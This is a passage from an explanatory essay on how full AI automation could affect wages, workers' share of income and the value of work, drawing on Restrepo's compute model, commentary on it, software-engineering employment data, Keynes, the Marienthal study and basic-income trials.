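A is the output from one unit of compute, C is the compute needed to replace a worker in the most compute-intensive task, H is the number of workers and Q is the total compute. More compute raises Q but not the wage, so the workers' share tends towards zero.

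Suppose a district's 100 workers plan the farming and repair the machines. Output is 2√(PR), where P is the amount of planning and R the amount of repair, so neither is much use without the other. Before automation, 50 people do each job, output is 100 and everyone earns 1. Then machines learn both jobs. It takes half a unit of compute to replace one planner and two units to replace one repairer, so all the workers move to repairs. The table also covers a district where machines can plan but never learn to repair.

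| Compute | Output, machines do both | Wage | Workers' share | Output, only people repair | Wage | Workers' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 100% | 100 | 1 | 100% |
| 200 | 400 | 2 | 50% | 400 | 2 | 50% |
| 1,800 | 2,000 | 2 | 10% | 1,200 | 6 | 50% |
| 19,800 | 20,000 | 2 | 1% | 3,980 | 20 | 50% |

If machines can do both jobs, the wage first doubles to 2, because cheap planning makes each repairer more productive, and then stays there however large the economy becomes. By the last row, these doubled wages make up 1% of all income. The other 99% goes to whoever owns the compute, so most of what people live on would depend on how they shared or taxed ownership of it.

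By Restrepo's figures, most of the fall in workers' share of income is still to come. He puts a human brain at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second and all the world's computers at about 10²¹, equivalent to between 1,000 and 100,000 brains. He also cites an estimate that compute could eventually reach 10⁵⁴. Eight billion people would then supply less than a trillionth of a trillionth of all computing power. A brain's processing power is only a rough guide to the cost of replacing its owner at work, but even if the comparison were off by a very large factor, people's share would still be tiny.

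### Can workers lose?

Restrepo argues that AI cannot leave workers as a group worse off than they would be without it. If it did, some of them could set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to produce. In a competitive market, wages outside the zone must therefore be at least as high as what workers could earn inside it.

The argument fails if the zone needs something scarce that the machines' owners also want. Farm workers who left to grow wheat by hand would need fields, and might not be able to afford the rent. Restrepo acknowledges this problem, though he expects AI to help expand the supply of land and energy. He adds that even if wages fell, wages and rents together would still rise, but that would do little for a worker who owns no land.

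In *Discussion*, a commentary on Restrepo's chapter, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) point out that his comparison starts from an economy with no automation, so it does not show that workers would gain by going from today's partial automation to full automation. They note that wages have tended to fall when automation took over the most expert part of people's work.

The table shows how large such a loss could be. When only people can repair, the wage reaches 20 in the last row. If machines then learned to repair, output would jump from 3,980 to 20,000 and the wage would fall to 2. Restrepo finds that wages drop suddenly like this if compute is plentiful and the last obstacle is a missing technique. If compute is scarce, firms automate gradually and wages change smoothly. He also expects total wages to rise throughout a gradual transition, although workers with certain skills may earn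 less for a while.

### Work that no machine can replace

Workers in the second district earn ten times as much as those in the first, though its economy is a fifth of the size. Their wages are higher because the amount they can repair limits all other production. The two districts differ only in whether enough compute can replace a repairer. Restrepo assumes it can, while economists who expect human work to keep its value assume it can't.

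He defends his side with the example of an AI therapist that equals the best in the world, knows its patient perfectly and never gets tired. It might use an enormous amount of compute, but he doubts that many people would insist on a human instead. He asks whether anyone would keep a sick child from better medical care because it lacked "the human touch". In his model, extra compute can make up for the lack of a human, as it can for other deficits.

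This is convincing for the child, whose parents want a cure, but less so when the person doing the work is part of what the buyer wants. Thompson and colleagues give the example of athletes, whom people watch for their struggle and achievement. A machine that ran 100 metres in four seconds, or even faster, would not replace a sprinter.

A task that machines can't do doesn't necessarily hold back the economy. Growth could continue with the same number of sprinters, for example, and Thompson and colleagues accept that growth may not require machines to do every job. Sprinters would gain most if richer customers spent a growing share of their income on sport. Restrepo's model leaves out such changes in taste, although the commentary cites evidence that people shift their spending towards healthcare, entertainment and education as they get richer.

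Edhan and Hellman, whose breakaway model describes automation that pays for itself, find that near full automation, total wages can shrink because fewer jobs are left, even as average pay in those jobs rises. They treat a job as a bundle of tasks that still needs a person if any one task does.

Suppose each job consists of five tasks and machines can do 90% of all tasks, chosen at random. About 41% of jobs would still include at least one task that only a person could do. If machines could do 99% of tasks, that share would fall to about 5%. The 41% figure is probably too high as an estimate of the jobs that would remain, because an employer could combine the leftover tasks from several jobs and give them to one worker.

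### What happened to the software engineers

In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and expect people to keep working, mostly at controlling AI. Factory owners gained little at first from replacing steam engines with electric ones, and they took about 40 years to rearrange their factories around the new source of power. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* explains that the prediction that AI will also change the economy slowly does not depend on AI itself improving slowly. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for the World Bank, Narayanan predicts that most tasks will eventually consist of specifying what AI is to do and keeping it under control.

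Software engineering is a good test of what work people would keep, because AI is very capable there and few regulations limit its use. In *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) divide the work into deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering something the team can answer for. AI has mainly sped up the writing. In a study of 100,000 developers that they cite, AI agents led to eight times as many lines of code but only 30% more software releases.

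The gain was so small because coding and debugging were only part of an engineer's job. In a keynote to AI researchers, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan guesses that they were about a third of it. If machines did that third instantly and the rest took as long as before, each engineer could produce at most 50% more.

US employment of software engineers has kept growing. Economists at the Federal Reserve estimate that it has grown about 3 percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI, though their method misses people who became self-employed. Narayanan and Kapoor examined several widely reported "AI layoffs" and found other explanations, such as financial pressure. New York asks companies that announce mass layoffs to declare whether AI was a cause. By late May 2026, only one company had said it was, in a layoff of 46 workers out of about 25,000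 in all the announced layoffs.

Those declarations are weak evidence, since a company may not want to admit to a state agency that it replaced people with software. The slowdown in hiring is more informative, because companies can shrink a workforce by not replacing people who leave. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) found a similar pattern across the economy, with much smaller effects in labour force surveys than in experiments, probably because companies take time to reorganise.

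These findings count against predictions of sudden mass unemployment, but they do not refute Restrepo's model, in which people also remain valuable as long as machines cannot do some essential part of the work. Software in 2026 resembles the district where machines plan and people repair, and the disagreement is about whether it will stay that way.

Narayanan and Kapoor give two reasons to think so. The first is that software keeps getting more complex, so when AI takes over one kind of decision, people move on to harder ones. This assumes that AI will not catch up with the harder decisions, which is risky given how quickly its abilities have grown. The second is that societies can choose, through law and custom, to keep people accountable. This reason would hold even if machines could do everything, provided that competition did not weaken the rules.

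Software engineers also have an advantage over farm workers. As Narayanan and Kapoor point out, people want far more software when it gets cheaper, but they can't eat much more food. All the engineers can keep their jobs if each produces 50% more and customers want 50% more software. But if each farm worker produces twice as much wheat and people eat the same amount, half the workers have to find other work.

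### Jobs that depend on preference or law

A job is least secure if people keep it only because they do it better than machines. Other roles exist because customers want a person or the law requires one, and these could last even after machines become more capable.

| Role | Main reason for a person to do it | How many it could employ |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing what the economy is for | Law, and a belief that people are entitled to choose | Everyone takes part, but few get paid |
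| Bearing legal responsibility | Law | As many as the law demands |
| Personal care and company | Preference, and for now ability | Potentially a large share of the population |
| Sport and live performance | Preference | Few, because audiences are large |
| Acting as a citizen | Law | Everyone, mostly unpaid |
| Standing by in case machines fail | Ability and safety rules | Few full-time jobs, but many people for a day or so a month |

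Narayanan compares the change in work to the replacement of rowing boats by ships, which need people to navigate and steer rather than row. The comparison explains why some work would remain, but not how much. A modern cargo ship carries far more than any rowing crew could move, with a crew of perhaps 20. Choosing the goals of an automated economy could also be important work but provide few jobs, since most people would do it as shoppers, shareholders and voters.

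Lawmakers could create almost any number of jobs by requiring a person to be responsible for the machines. In a district with 1,000 machines, requiring one supervisor for every ten would create 100 jobs, while requiring one for every thousand would create a single job. But the job has little value if the supervisor cannot check or change what the machines do, because the salary would then be closer to payment for risking blame than payment for work. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes people who are blamed when an automated system fails, although they had little control over it.

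Care could employ many more people than sport, because an aide can help only one person at a time, while a million people can watch the same match. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counts about four million home health and personal care aides, compared with roughly 20,000 professional athletes. If everybody wanted one hour a week of someone's undivided attention, and each worker provided 35 such hours a week, about 3% of the population would be employed providing it. If everybody wanted an hour a day, it would be 20%.

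It is uncertain whether people would pay for that much human company. Some patients might find it less embarrassing to have a machine wash them. Preferences also change as people get used to a technology. Passengers once expected an operator in the lift, and Narayanan and Kapoor note that lift operator was the only one of 270 occupations in the 1950 US census that automation eliminated. Care workers would also need customers with money, so the residents could not earn a living by caring for one another unless income from the machines reached enough of them.

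Citizenship could become a paid occupation for some. Classical Athens enrolled 6,000 jurors a year by lot and paid them for the days they served, although no one thought they were the 6,000 best judges in the city. They sat because they were citizens. (Athenian citizens could spare the time partly because enslaved people did much of the other work.)

Residents could also join the crews that practise old skills in case the machines fail. If 100 residents each practised one day a month, they would work 1,200 days a year, or about five full-time jobs. That would replace very little lost employment, but it would give many residents a task that others might one day depend on, and the district has a good reason to pay for it.

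Restrepo ends his chapter by worrying that people would lose this sense of being needed. If half of today's workers stopped working, the economy would collapse, but in the economy he imagines, nobody would notice much difference. This concerns people as a group, however. Employers can already replace most individual workers within a few months, and many of those workers still find their work worthwhile. Parents and friends are much harder to replace, and the model does not suggest that the people close to them would miss them any less.

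### Keynes and the fifteen-hour week

In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), the British economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that people in the leading economies would be four to eight times better off within a century. He thought three-hour shifts, or a fifteen-hour week, would then satisfy people's remaining urge to work. He also feared a general "nervous breakdown" among people who had lost their usual purpose.

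The rise in American output per person is within the range Keynes gave, but private-sector employees in the United States still average about 34 hours a week. One reason, which Keynes had allowed for, is that people want to be ahead of others. He distinguished this desire, which he thought might never be satisfied, from needs that people feel whatever others have. People who have enough bread can also still compete for houses by the sea, because more output does not create more coastline. Thompson and colleagues add that people who have met their basic needs may look for fulfilling work, in which case full automation would take away something they want.

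Full automation could weaken the financial reason to work long hours much more than growth since 1930 has. In the last row of the table, machines can do both jobs. If the 100 workers own equal shares of the compute, each receives 198 from the machines and 2 in wages, so they would lose only 1% of their income by quitting and could treat work as a hobby. If someone else owns the compute, they have only the 2 in wages to live on and need to keep working.

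### A village without work

*Marienthal* (1933), by Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel, describes what happened in an Austrian village after its textile factory closed. When they studied the village in the early 1930s, about three-quarters of its 478 families depended on unemployment relief.

The villagers had far more free time but did less with it. Loans from the workers' library fell by about half between 1929 and 1931, even though it had stopped charging for them. The researchers timed people on the main street and found that men walked slowly and often stopped. Many men no longer carried a watch. Women had also lost their wages, but they moved faster because they still had the work of running their households.

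Jahoda later argued that, besides money, a job gives people a timetable, contact with others outside the family, a part in a shared purpose, a social position and a reason to be active. Ruan makes a similar list, adding skills, care and bargaining power, and argues that each would need its own replacement. For example, a choir could provide a timetable and company, but not bargaining power.

Marienthal is a weak guide to a rich automated economy because its people were so poor. Families the researchers called unbroken had about 34 schillings a month per adult, while those they called apathetic had about 19. Relief rules also discouraged activity. One man lost his payments after earning a little money by playing the harmonica. The study cannot separate the effects of losing work from those of losing income and the freedom to earn.

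Unemployment today brings the shame of lacking a job when most other people have one. Andrew Clark's *Unemployment as a Social Norm* (2003) found that unemployed people in Britain suffered less where more of the people around them were also out of work. If hardly anyone had a job, people might feel no shame about not having one.

Retirement removes much of the shame of not working and usually comes with a pension. *Changing Identity* (Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb, 2014) found that long-term unemployed Germans became more satisfied with their lives when they retired, although they had no job before or after. This suggests that part of the harm of unemployment comes from failing to meet an expectation to work. But retired people can usually look back on decades of work, unlike a 20-year-old who had never been needed at work. Retired people's health problems also make the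 comparison harder.

### What people did with free money

Trials of basic income come closer to separating money from work, because people receive the money whether or not they have a job. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest recent American trial, run by the research organisation OpenResearch. It gave 1,000 randomly chosen people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years, and 2,000 others $50 a month for comparison. The German Institute for Economic Research evaluated a smaller trial with larger payments. The Finnish government tested a basic income for unemployed people in 2017 and 2018. In Kenya, Banerjee, Faye and colleagues are studying payments from the charity GiveDirectly that will last up to 12 years.

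| Trial | Recipients and payment | Effect on work | Effect on well-being |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,000 people on low incomes, $1,000 a month for three years | One to two hours less a week | Less stress in the first year, but the effect faded by the second |
| Germany | Just over 100 people living alone, €1,200 a month for three years | No clear change in hours | Greater life satisfaction |
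| Finland | 2,000 unemployed people, €560 a month for two years | About six more days of work in a year | Greater life satisfaction |
| Kenya | Thousands of people in 195 villages, about $0.75 a day for up to 12 years | No overall fall, but a shift to self-employment | Modestly better during the pandemic |

People did not give up work in large numbers in any of these trials. The Americans used much of the extra time for leisure. The Finnish well-being figures deserve some caution because fewer than a third of the people surveyed replied. A change in the benefit rules in 2018 may also have affected the Finnish employment result.

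The trials are weak evidence about a life without work, since most of the payments were too small to live on and all were temporary. The American grant was about 40% of the average recipient's household income and lasted three years, so anyone who left a good job because of it would have had to find another when it ended. The Kenyan payments last longer, but the recipients were very poor and could use the money to start a business, which gave them a reason to work more.

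Studies of permanent or larger payments answer some of these objections. *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (Jones and Marinescu, 2022) found that Alaska's yearly dividend, usually only one or two thousand dollars, did not reduce employment, though it raised the share of people in part-time work by 1.8 percentage points. Swedish lottery winners have received much more, and *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply* (Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues, 2017) found that their yearly earnings fell by about 1% of the prize, or roughly $1,000 for someone who won $100,000. A later study found that large winners remained more satisfied with their lives over a decade after winning.

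So unearned money does not seem to make people miserable or idle. But the lottery winners and the Alaskans could keep their jobs, and their employers still needed somebody to do them. Researchers can't use a trial of income without work to find out how people would feel if nobody's work were needed.
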